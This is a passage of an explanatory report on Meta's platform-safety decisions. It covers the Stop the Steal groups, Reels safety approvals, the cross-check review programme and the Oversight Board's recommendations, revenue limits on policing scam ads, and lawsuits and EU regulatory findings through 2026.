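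In the passage of the task force's report that BuzzFeed News quotes, the words "helped incite" describe the movements. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) instead presents the report as an admission that Facebook itself "helped incite" the attack.

The dates weaken the claim that turning off the emergency measures caused the failure. The first Stop the Steal group grew in early November, when the invitation limit and the ban on recommending new groups were in force. Facebook identified 321 such groups by the end of November, before most of the rollback, and acted against only 43 of them. Moderators had no rule against denying an election result, so they could act only after a group had broken enough other rules.

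Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, wanted tougher action against the groups. Facebook could have applied a rule it had written for violent conspiracy networks, but chose not to. But Fishman thought a general ban on election denial was impossible, because it would have silenced much of the American right. More safety staff or a longer emergency would not have settled whether to ban election denial.

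Facebook kept weighing the invitation limit against growth. In August 2020, when safety staff wanted to cap invitations, a policy manager recalled an earlier case in which 500 users had sent 70,000 invitations to groups with vaccine misinformation. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, had been a "hard 'no'" on restricting them. According to the investigators, Facebook ended the election limit in December because of its effect on group growth. But Michigan Public reports that after the election Facebook tightened the limit to 30 invitations a day and kept it in place. The investigators' date is probably more reliable, since they had Facebook's full list of measures.

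In February 2021 the growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all emergency limits on groups. A staff analysis found that lower invitation limits cut accepted invitations by 16 to 29% and daily active groups by 1 to 2%, with no statistically significant effect on the outcomes staff cared about most. Facebook decided to keep the limit for emergencies only. That was reasonable if the concern was the average group, but an average can hide the effect on the few groups that 137 people were filling. Staff also noted in the analysis that the limit had stopped 400 people in the original Stop the Steal group from sending more invitations on 4 November alone.

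*Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, which the committee's investigators wrote for Just Security, reports little direct evidence that revenue was to blame for this around the 2020 election, although they had expected to find it. Staff who wanted stronger action met political objections more often than financial ones. The main exception is the invitation limit, where the trade-off was with growth.

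### Instagram Reels and the right to say no

Competition with TikTok put more direct commercial pressure on safety work. Facebook launched Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, in 2020 and renamed itself Meta in 2021. In March 2026 the BBC published accounts from former employees for its documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*, which also covered TikTok. MyJoyOnline carried the full report.

Matt Motyl, a senior researcher at the company until 2023, said that safety staff needed the consent of the teams running Reels to introduce a feature to protect users. He said the Reels teams had "incentives to not let those products launch" because toxic material drew more engagement.

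Staffing was also lopsided. Another former senior employee said that Reels got 700 staff while safety teams could not get two child-protection specialists and ten people for election work. Brandon Silverman, who had sold Facebook the monitoring tool CrowdTangle, also remembered safety teams struggling to hire a handful of people while another team announced its 700 staff. Rosen put the total number of people working on safety and security at Meta at more than 40,000 in 2021. The refusals are therefore a poor guide to the company's total safety spending, but they suggest which requests it treated as urgent.

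Internal research that Motyl gave the BBC found more harmful comments on Reels than on posts in the main Instagram feed. Bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent, hate speech 19% and violence and incitement 7%. The BBC does not give the underlying rates, so the absolute differences are unclear. The comparison fits Motyl's complaint that Reels launched without enough protection, but doesn't prove it, because Reels may also have attracted different users or different videos.

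An engineer the BBC calls Tim made the most serious allegation. He said his team had been reducing the spread of borderline content, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories, until managers told it to stop limiting posts that users were engaging with. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said. He attributed the decision to a senior vice president who he believed reported directly to Zuckerberg.

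Meta denied all of this. "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong," the company said, citing its strict policies, its spending on safety and its new protections for teenagers. Tim is anonymous and the published report shows no written order, so his account is weaker evidence than the research documents. Motyl's description of the approval process is more specific and resembles what Facebook's own emails show about 2020. In August 2026, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety engineer, testified that his concerns about child safety had been ignored, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Whistleblower Says Mark Zuckerberg Is Only Pretending to Care About Child Safety*.

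### A central team with a veto, or safety staff in every product team

Facebook told the committee that it had broken up Civic Integrity to make its safety work more efficient and to apply the team's lessons across the rest of the organisation. There is a decent case for spreading safety staff across product teams, because they can raise problems while engineers are still designing a feature and they know which changes are practical.

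Cooperation of this kind worked at least once. In August 2020 staff warned that harmful political groups were growing faster than Facebook's systems could handle. Rosen wrote that Tom Alison, then a vice president of engineering, was "very supportive" of slowing them down. The company set up a task force and a tool to send risky groups to reviewers sooner, and by December it had removed 400 groups as a result, with more than a billion views between them. But this cooperation depended on a sympathetic executive. Motyl's account of Reels describes what happens when the product team's incentives conflict with safety work.

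Spreading safety staff across teams can also leave nobody clearly responsible. By 2022 about 60 people at Meta worked mainly on elections while others divided their time, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. The election team in 2020 had included more than 300 people from across the company. In a statement reproduced in Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*, Chakrabarti, who had left by then, complained that Meta's published plans for the 2022 elections included no temporary ranking changes, which he called "a big step backwards from 2020".

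A central team keeps its expertise together and is harder to ignore, but Civic Integrity had no veto, so we cannot judge from its record how well a veto would work. Meta's Responsible Innovation team, a group of 20-odd people including ethicists, could only advise. PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'* reports that the team persuaded Facebook Dating not to offer a filter by race. Meta disbanded it in 2022.

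A veto over launches would probably have mattered most for Reels, where a safety team could have delayed the product until its comment protections were ready. It would have helped much less with Stop the Steal, where staff needed permission to write a rule, start a study or keep an emergency measure running.

A veto also has a drawback. A team responsible only for preventing harm has little reason to count the harmless posts its measures suppress, and classifiers this imprecise would suppress many. Zuckerberg asked for briefings on excessive enforcement in June 2020, after Facebook had acted against a group he belonged to. His motive was partly personal, but someone in the company has to consider excessive enforcement too.

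Iyer, Chakrabarti and Cunningham wanted the people applying the content rules not to answer to the people managing relations with politicians, a narrower demand than a veto. Cunningham thought Facebook could easily have made decisions about applying the rules independent. European law similarly requires the largest platforms to have an independent compliance function. Separating the two groups would have removed one conflict of interest, but it would not have affected the decisions Zuckerberg made himself, such as limiting proportional demotion to emergencies. Several former employees told the investigators that he was happy with Kaplan's role and that blaming Kaplan drew attention away from Zuckerberg.

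## Cross-check: a second human review for prominent accounts

Meta's *cross-check* programme gives some posts extra human review before the company enforces its rules against them. For years it covered only accounts on internal lists, which included politicians, celebrities, publishers and large advertisers. Meta wanted to avoid wrongly removing their posts, but posts that did break the rules also stayed up during the extra review. The hardest decisions could involve the public policy department, which had also held final approval over Civic Integrity's work.

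### Why some accounts got a second review

Automated enforcement produces many false positives, and a mistake harms Meta more when the account is prominent. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* gives the example of a president whose posts Facebook removes and whose government could ban or restrict Facebook's business. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, Clegg (2021) instead stressed activists who expose violence and journalists who report from conflict zones. The cross-check lists included both kinds of account, as well as "advertisers of high value", whom Meta protected partly for revenue.

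That description comes from Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, which dates the programme to 2013. Until September 2020 most employees could add an account to the lists. By October 2021 the lists covered about 660,000 users, pages, groups and other entities.

A confidential internal review in 2019 had already found widespread favouritism. It warned that the favoured users, unlike everyone else, could break the rules "without any consequences" (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Platformer). The review dealt with "whitelisting", which blocks enforcement altogether, whereas cross-check delays it. Meta calls whitelisting exemptions "technical corrections" and says each covers a particular rule for a particular account. In the past, however, different teams gave the same account different exemptions, which together shielded it from many rules.

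The Oversight Board learned of cross-check in 2021 while it was considering Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook. In May it asked Meta to publish the programme's error rates. After the Journal reported on documents from Frances Haugen that September, Meta asked the Board for advice. The Board responded in December 2022 with its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. Meta had fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions. It refused to hand over the list of protected accounts, citing privacy, and took almost five months to supply a version without names. For a quarter of the Instagram accounts, that version gave no country, language or reason for protection.

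### From a flag to a final decision

The opinion describes up to five reviews for a post from a listed account:

1. A classifier or a reviewer decides that the post breaks a rule. Meta would normally enforce the rule at this point, but it leaves a listed account's post up.
2. A regional team that knows the language and the local context reviews the post.
3. The Early Response Team, which has more policy expertise, reviews it again. This team can make exceptions, for example for newsworthy posts, and is the first that can authorise enforcement.
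4. If the case is unusually difficult or risky for the company, specialists in content policy, public policy, communications and law join the review.
5. In rare cases, senior executives decide.

If a reviewer finds the post harmless, the process ends and the post stays up. Meta removes the post only if it is judged a violation at every stage it reaches.

This rule reduces wrongful removals but leaves more violating posts up. Suppose every reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. With one review, Meta would remove 90% of violating posts and 10% of harmless ones. If two reviewers had to agree, it would remove 81% of violating posts and 1% of harmless ones. Meta accepted this trade-off, telling the Board that preventing wrongful removals generally mattered more than limiting views of violating posts, because of "the perception of censorship".

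The reviewers' mistakes are probably not independent. Members of the Early Response Team were not required to know a post's language and relied on the regional team's translations and notes, so a misleading translation could mislead both teams.

Listed accounts were also judged under a fuller set of rules, because some of Meta's rules and exceptions depend on context and only specialised teams may apply them. About 0.01% of the posts Meta marked for enforcement reached such a team through cross-check, but a listed account's post was guaranteed to reach one before Meta could remove it. The Board pointed out that this made Meta's assurance that the same rules applied to everyone misleading.

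In 2021 Meta added a second path, which it opened to all users in early 2022. Software called the cross-check ranker scores flagged posts by the sensitivity of the topic and the account, the severity of the penalty, the chance of a false positive and the expected audience. High-scoring posts stay up while they wait for review, but the regional teams must review posts from listed accounts first. If nobody reaches a post from the second path within two to four days, it "times out" and Meta carries out the original decision.

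By late 2021 cross-check was handling several thousand items a day, most of them through this newer path. Which account posted an item still mattered there, because the ranker weighted the sensitivity of the topic and of the account most heavily.

### How long posts stayed up

Meta aimed to complete the regional review of a listed account's post within 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation. Final decisions took more than five days on average, and the longest took 222 days. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 days for posts from Afghanistan and Syria.

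Meta said the posts that waited longest were the less serious ones. But it acknowledged that "most views happen when content is fresh", so removing a post after 12 days does little to limit its audience.

The best-known case involved the Brazilian footballer Neymar. According to press reports cited in the opinion, he posted intimate images of another person on Facebook and Instagram without that person's consent, which Meta's rules clearly forbid. The posts stayed up for more than a day while they waited for review, and users viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta later blamed the delay on a backlog.

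Meta normally disables the account of anyone who posts such images. When the Board asked what had happened to Neymar's account, Meta eventually disclosed that it had only removed the posts. The company later announced a deal for him to stream games exclusively on Facebook Gaming. Nothing in the opinion shows that the prospect of a deal affected the penalty, but the case shows why the Board wanted commercial relationships kept out of these decisions.

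A little over a day was quick by cross-check's standards. Neymar had more than 100 million followers, so the video would probably have reached millions of people even if Meta had met its 12-hour target. Faster review would have reduced the harm, but preventing most of it would have required hiding the video during the review.

### Whom the lists favoured

Meta had a team to make sure that eligible government officials were on the lists, and it used criteria such as spending to select businesses. It had no comparable system for finding journalists and human rights defenders, and left that to staff who knew the local market. One employee could add an account without anyone else checking the decision.

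Meta also ranked accounts partly by how much trouble a mistake would cause inside the company. It tagged an account "extremely high severity" if a wrongful removal was likely to reach the chief executive or the chief operating officer. A dissident whom a government is trying to silence may badly need protection but have no way to reach Meta's executives.

The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the posts that went through list-based review. The Board linked this to advertising, since revenue per user there was about 12 times that in the Asia-Pacific region. Part of the gap could be because many internationally famous people and companies are based in North America. But spending was one of Meta's criteria for businesses, which supports the Board's explanation.

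Business partners and rights defenders then competed for the same reviewers. Because there were too few reviewers, violating posts from listed accounts stayed up longer, while posts from ordinary users, on the second path, were removed if nobody reviewed them in time. Many of those removals were probably mistakes, because reviewers found no violation in 70 to 80% of the second-path posts they did reach. The share of mistakes may have been lower among the posts they didn't reach if they reviewed the likeliest mistakes first.

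This percentage is the *overturn rate*, the share of flagged posts that the extra review finds harmless. Meta used it to judge whether cross-check was working, and wanted it to be high. For listed accounts, it ranged from 30% to 90% over different periods. But the overturn rate doesn't measure whether the second decision was correct, since reviewers who approved every flagged celebrity post would produce a rate of 100%. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked the accuracy of cross-check decisions, so neither Meta nor the Board could say whether cross-check produced better decisions than ordinary review.

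### The case for keeping a second review

Even with that weakness, an overturn rate of 70 to 80% is fairly strong evidence that ordinary enforcement was flagging many harmless posts. The Board's own cases include Meta's wrongful removal of an Indigenous artist's work against hatred, a news outlet's report on the Taliban, and a post about the symptoms of breast cancer.

Some speakers are more exposed to such mistakes than others. Journalists who cover armed groups have to name them, and people who condemn a racist insult often repeat it. Opponents can also organise mass reports against a dissident. A list can protect these people before Meta wrongly removes a post, whereas an appeal helps them only afterwards. For this reason, Platformer defended second review in principle but criticised the unequal access to it. The Oversight Board also wanted Meta to restructure the programme rather than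 abolish it.

Deciding what to do with a post while it awaits the second review is harder. When the overturn rate for listed accounts was 30%, Meta was leaving up 70 violating posts for every 30 harmless ones it kept up. Hiding all 100 would have also hidden the harmless posts during the hours when they were most valuable, which matters if one of them is a reporter's video of an attack. The Board said Meta should immediately remove or hide posts suspected of severe violations, and could slow the spread of those suspected of less serious ones.

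### What Meta accepted and refused

The Board made 32 recommendations. In March 2023 Meta said it would implement 11 fully and 15 in part, take no action on five, and continue assessing one. The table lists the main recommendations and Meta's responses at the time.

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Stop running the programme with a backlog | Accepted |
| Remove or hide severe violations during review | Accepted; Meta said it already removed some "extremely high severity" posts |
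| Let users appeal to the Board in every eligible case | Accepted |
| Separate users protected for human rights reasons from business partners | Accepted in part, "wherever possible" |
| Keep business interests out of decisions on posts of public importance | Accepted in part; Meta would continue to consult public policy staff |
| Have at least two employees approve each new listed account | Accepted in part; Meta offered audits and quality checks instead |
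| Remove accounts from the lists if they often break the rules | Accepted in part; violations would lead to an earlier audit |
| Publish overturn rates, delays and error rates | Accepted in part; Meta did not commit to specific figures |
| Let users apply for protection under public criteria | Refused |
| Publicly mark protected politicians, media and business partners | Refused |
| Publish how many views violating posts collect during review | Refused |

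Some of the partial acceptances were close to refusals. The Board wanted a second person to approve each addition to the lists, and Meta declined because this would take staff away from urgent cases. The Board also wanted the teams deciding on posts of public importance not to report to anyone who managed government relations. Kaushik Iyer and Samidh Chakrabarti had proposed something similar inside Facebook in 2020. Meta told the Board that its operations staff already reported separately from public policy and that no single team determined the outcome.

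Meta opposed publicly marking accounts mainly for security reasons. It expected hackers to target marked accounts, and feared that the marks would encourage false reports and abuse of the system. The Board had considered these risks but thought that stronger account protection could reduce them, and its proposal exempted human rights defenders. Without marks, a user who reports a politician's post cannot tell why it stays up. Users can now ask Meta to take them off the cross-check list, but Meta will not confirm whether they are on it.

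### Whether delays and errors fell

Meta said it had cleared the backlog for listed accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023). The only published figure on delays is encouraging. For 90% of the cases created in the first half of 2023, resolution took 96% less time than in the second half of 2022, a cut that would turn 12 days into about half a day. The number of accounts with technical corrections, which exempt them outright from particular rules, fell by 55%.

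The figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases, where a 222-day wait would fall, and includes no average in hours or days. Faster decisions also aren't necessarily more careful. Meta had said it might let the original decision take effect when too many posts were waiting, which would shorten the queue without any extra review.

Other changes went more slowly. In late 2024 Meta began expanding cross-check to reduce wrongful enforcement for more users. It moved regional staff to the final stage of review, so they no longer had time to search regularly for people who ought to be on the lists, which set back the effort to make the lists fairer.

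In March 2025 the cross-check teams asked the Board how they could cover more users. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) describes how Meta then invested more in Dynamic Multi Review, while its most specialised reviewers kept handling sensitive material such as journalism and activism. Dynamic Multi Review sends a case to further reviewers and follows the majority decision. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how many people have seen the post and how much harm it could do.

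A majority vote treats the two kinds of mistake equally. If three independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time, for both violating and harmless posts. It therefore leaves up about 3% of violating posts, compared with 19% under the two-step rule in the earlier example. A majority vote is also easier to offer to ordinary users, because it does not depend on a list. The gain in accuracy shrinks if the reviewers rely on the same poor translation or misunderstand a rule in the same way. Turner does not report how many more users the system now covers or how many mistakes it has prevented.

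By the end of 2025 Meta had created a process for regional teams to nominate accounts before sensitive local events, and specialists outside the public policy team were checking the list of politicians and government bodies. But Meta had gone back to "assessing feasibility" on separating human rights cases from business partners. It said it could now measure false positives across the system but was still validating the figures before deciding what to publish. Three years after the Board's opinion, Meta had not published any figure showing that cross-check's error rate had fallen.

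## Limits on lost revenue in Meta's policing of scam advertisements

Meta's cross-check programme protected some large advertisers partly because of their revenue. The conflict of interest is more direct with scam advertisements, because Meta earns money from the rule-breaking post itself. In November and December 2025 the news agency Reuters published several stories, based on four years of internal documents, about how the company weighed that money against enforcement. The stories won a Pulitzer Prize and are collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

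Late in 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which showed clear signs of fraud. It put its revenue from these ads at about $7 billion a year. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. His objection applies less to the $7 billion estimate, which covers a much narrower group of ads.

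### Bans, penalty bids and repeat victims

Meta banned an advertiser only if a classifier estimated at least a 95% chance that it was committing fraud. Suppose the estimates are accurate and 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent. Banning them all would stop about 90 fraudsters and shut out about 10 honest businesses, but under the 95% rule Meta bans none. That rule minimises total harm only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as letting 19 fraudsters carry on (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). That is a high ratio given that each fraudster may have many victims, although a wrongful ban can ruin a small business that depends on Facebook for customers.

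In 2024 Meta began charging suspected fraudsters below the threshold more for their ads. Advertisers bid against each other to show a user an ad, and these "penalty bids" raised the price a suspect had to pay to win. Suppose an honest shop offers $5 to show someone an ad. A scammer would normally have to offer slightly more than $5, but if Meta counts only half of the scammer's offer, the scammer has to pay more than $10. A scammer who expects to make $8 from the ad drops out, while one who expects to make $15 stays and pays Meta twice as much as it would have earned without the penalty. The penalty therefore works best on the least profitable scams and leaves the most profitable ones running.

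Stone said Meta charged suspicious advertisers higher prices to make them less competitive. He said tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total ad revenue, which suggests that Meta did not introduce the penalty mainly to make money. But the penalty also gave Meta an alternative to banning advertisers it had good reason to distrust. In 2024, staff found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, broke Meta's rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more for ads and kept it as a customer. It told Reuters that it later cut ties with the firm, whose listed headquarters did not exist.

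Meta staff noted that users who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them. Meta's ad personalisation system chooses ads partly by what a user has shown interest in, and it treats a click on a fraudulent investment ad as interest in investments. Ranked feeds have the same feedback loop, but here it directs scam ads to the people most likely to lose money. Those people are also worth more to scammers, who can then better afford the penalty price.

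Meta gave advertisers that broke its rules many more chances if they spent heavily. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. One employee tried to draw attention to the problem with a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints. Colleagues praised it, but Reuters checked five accounts named in one report and found two still running more than six months after the report. Meta took those two down after Reuters asked about them.

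### The 0.15% guardrail

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a document from that February. Meta took in about $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. In November 2024, staff had estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk" alone, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. If the team had applied the entire limit to those ads, it could have cut only about 4% of the revenue from them.

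The limit also counted revenue from legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake. If honest advertisers accounted for a fifth of the lost revenue, only $108 million of the allowance would have gone toward stopping scams. Counting these mistakes gave the team another reason to act only when it was nearly certain. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious," and added, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

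Some limit is defensible, because a faulty classifier could block thousands of honest businesses before anyone noticed. But a limit on total lost revenue counts money from scammers as well as money from honest advertisers. Meta could instead have limited how many honest advertisers the team blocked by mistake, which would have protected them without also protecting income from scams.

Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager's message suggests that staff treated it as one, though Reuters does not report a case in which the team reached it and had to stop. The comparison with $3.5 billion may also make the limit look tighter than it was. When Meta blocks an ad, the next bidder in the auction takes its place, so Meta loses only part of the price. If Meta counted its losses this way, the team could have blocked considerably more than $135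 million of ads.

Meta expected fines for scam ads of up to $1 billion. In the November 2024 document, staff wrote that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads", and that leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to act. Stone denied that this was company policy. A month earlier, executives had given Mark Zuckerberg a plan that focused on countries where they feared regulation soon. They then set targets to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% in 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. At Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, 5.8% would be about $9.5 billion a year.

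### Reports that nobody acted on

Meta's safety staff estimated that by 2023, Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports, and its goal was to reduce that share to 75%. The figures cover scam messages rather than ads, but they show how little users could achieve by reporting fraud.

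In one case, a hacker took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. She reported it repeatedly and asked her friends to do the same. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. About a month after the hack, a former army officer who trusted her told her he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account offline.

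Cuts to staff and computing power explain some of this. By early 2023 Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, and it told safety staff to limit their use of computing resources and "keep the lights on". Stone said the company had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

Some scams were within Meta's rules, so more reviewers would not have caught them all. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams in autumn 2024, staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, such as ads for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". In April 2025 staff found that an account posing as Canada's prime minister had bought $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam ads, and noted that the policies then in force would not flag it. Stone said Meta removed those ads for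 other reasons.

Meta's main evidence of progress is that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% over the 18 months to November 2025. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much progress the drop shows, given that Meta had been failing to act on so many valid reports. Users who see nothing happen may stop reporting, and more convincing scams may also draw fewer reports. The share of scams in a random sample of ads would be better evidence, but no platform publishes that figure.

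Platformer also points out that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, while Meta had removed 134 million by November 2025. This is weak evidence that Meta did worse, since Google sells more advertising and may have received more scam ads. Stronger evidence comes from an internal Meta review of forums where fraudsters discuss their trade, which concluded in April 2025 that "it is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google".

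### The China team

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Those ads brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024, and the company calculated that 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned material.

Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large Chinese agencies, which share their accounts with smaller agencies and their clients. Meta gave the large agencies' ads special protection. When software flagged one, it kept running until a person reviewed it, much as posts from prominent users did under cross-check. A review could take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

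Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested this protection in November 2025 with ads promising a 10% return every week. Meta's systems quickly shut down an ad he placed without an agency. He then told three smaller agencies that he wanted to run banned ads, and all three set up accounts for him through larger agencies. The new ads began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people over a week.

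In April 2024, safety staff warned their leaders that Meta needed to invest much more to reduce the harm from Chinese advertisers. The company set up a dedicated team, which cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China in the second half of the year. At 2024 sales, the reduction is worth about $1.8 billion a year.

Late in 2024 Meta asked the team to pause its work, "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to an internal document. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese agencies. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, puts the number of reinstated agencies at 4,000. These agencies brought in advertising worth $240 million a year, half of which broke Meta's safety rules. Meta restored the freeze later that year, but by mid-2025 banned ads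 were back to about 16% of its revenue from China.

Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its disbanding. He said Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. But managers wrote in February 2025 that they would no longer try to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world, and would aim only to "maintain the % of global harm". Stone said this was a decision to focus on the most serious risks worldwide. The rebound shows that Meta could halve the problem within months and then chose not to keep it there. How much the team alone had achieved is unclear, because Meta changed its treatment of agencies at about the same time.

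In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had bought $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts under partner protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind the accounts, and a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, but first wanted to check that colleagues working on ad growth would not object. Stone said these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

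Rob Leathern, who once led Facebook's work on advertising integrity, told Lazarus that Meta could measure each agency's violation rate and drop the worst agencies. Early in 2025 Meta had tried a milder penalty, paying lower commissions to agencies that placed too many bad ads, but many did not change their tactics.

### Advertiser verification and the Ad Library

Checking advertisers' identities before they can buy ads would make it harder for banned fraudsters to return under new names. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's staff believed they could introduce verification in any country within six weeks. They estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and might reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or 32 times the 0.15% guardrail. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

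In 2024, regulators in Taiwan ordered platforms to verify every advertiser and told Meta it would pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. Its tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%. Taiwan's government reported falls of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but it had also introduced its own scanning software and a public reporting portal. Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries, so some of the harm moved there.

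In Japan, Meta focused on removing the scam ads that regulators were likely to see. Japanese officials judged the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta staff collected the search terms that Japanese users most often used to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta then used the method in other countries, including the United States.

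Stone replied that the deleted ads also disappeared from the platforms, so users benefited. That is true of those ads, but once Meta concentrated on the searches regulators were likely to run, regulators could no longer learn much from a clean result about the ads they had not searched for.

### Lawsuits, regulators and Meta's new targets

In March 2026, Meta (2026) promised that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It also announced new software for detecting impersonation and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The verification target is a real change for Meta, which had accepted advertiser verification only where the law required it. However, a revenue target can leave many small advertisers unverified, and Meta's analysis in 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were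 promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products. Meta says the remaining 10% of revenue will come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops.

The Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the US Congress, asked Meta in February for the size of its anti-scam workforce and its response rate to user complaints for each year since 2020. Those rates would show whether Meta had reduced the share of valid reports it ignored or wrongly rejected, which had been 96%.

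US courts have disagreed about how far Meta is responsible for what its advertisers say. The main obstacle for people who sue the company is Section 230, a 1996 law that broadly protects websites from liability for material their users post. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said Facebook ads had drawn them into a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese stock. They argued that Meta's AI tools had helped write the ads. In Horwitz's test, Meta's software had similarly offered to add the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" to his ad.

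In March 2026 the judge ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta if its software had generated some of the false statements, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. Meta also argued that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. The judge called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software and could not then claim ignorance of what it let through. Goldman's blog criticises him for moving too quickly past the question of when a machine "knows" something. But in June the judge dismissed the investors' case because a federal law bars state-law suits of this kind over false statements about securities, and in July another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason.

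Two other suits have gone further. American Banker reports that one by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, whose likeness scammers used in cryptocurrency ads, has reached the stage where the two sides exchange evidence. In *Calise v. Meta*, a judge let users pursue a claim that Meta had broken promises in its terms of service, according to MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*. The *Bouck* judge had rejected a contract claim because he read the terms as setting duties for users, not for Meta.

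Public authorities and consumer groups have also sued, often relying on the leaked documents. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025 (Reuters, *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams*, 2025). Santa Clara County, California, followed in May 2026, seeking penalties and restitution for victims. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the county's suit relied on reporting that "distorts our motives". The Consumer Federation of America sued in Washington, DC, and in June Meta asked the court to dismiss that case (*Defendant’s Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, 2026). Winters, writing for the federation, says Meta's main argument is that users gave up the right to bring such a case when they accepted its terms of service.

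The largest potential penalty is in Europe. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor done enough to reduce it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. It suggested advertiser verification, better reporting tools, and more training and resources for human reviewers. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and can contest them before the Commission decides. A fine could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide annual revenue, which exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be more than $12 billion. That is far above the $1 billion in fines that Meta had expected,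 but less than two years of income from high-risk scam ads at the 2024 rate.

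## Contract reviewers: targets, working conditions and missing languages

Most reviewers work for outsourcing firms such as Accenture and Telus, so the European Commission's suggestion that Meta give its reviewers more training and resources also concerns its contractors. The platform writes the rules and audits the results, while the contractor hires, pays and manages the staff. This arrangement affects how long a reviewer can spend on a post, what counts as a mistake, and whether anyone on the shift can read the language the post is written in.

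### A shift in Phoenix

*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019, The Verge) draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of the contractor Cognizant in Phoenix, Arizona, where about 1,000 people reviewed posts for Facebook. One of them, whom Newton calls Miguel, locks away his phone, finds a free desk and clicks "resume reviewing". Posts arrive in no particular order, so a racist joke may come just before a murder filmed by a drug cartel.

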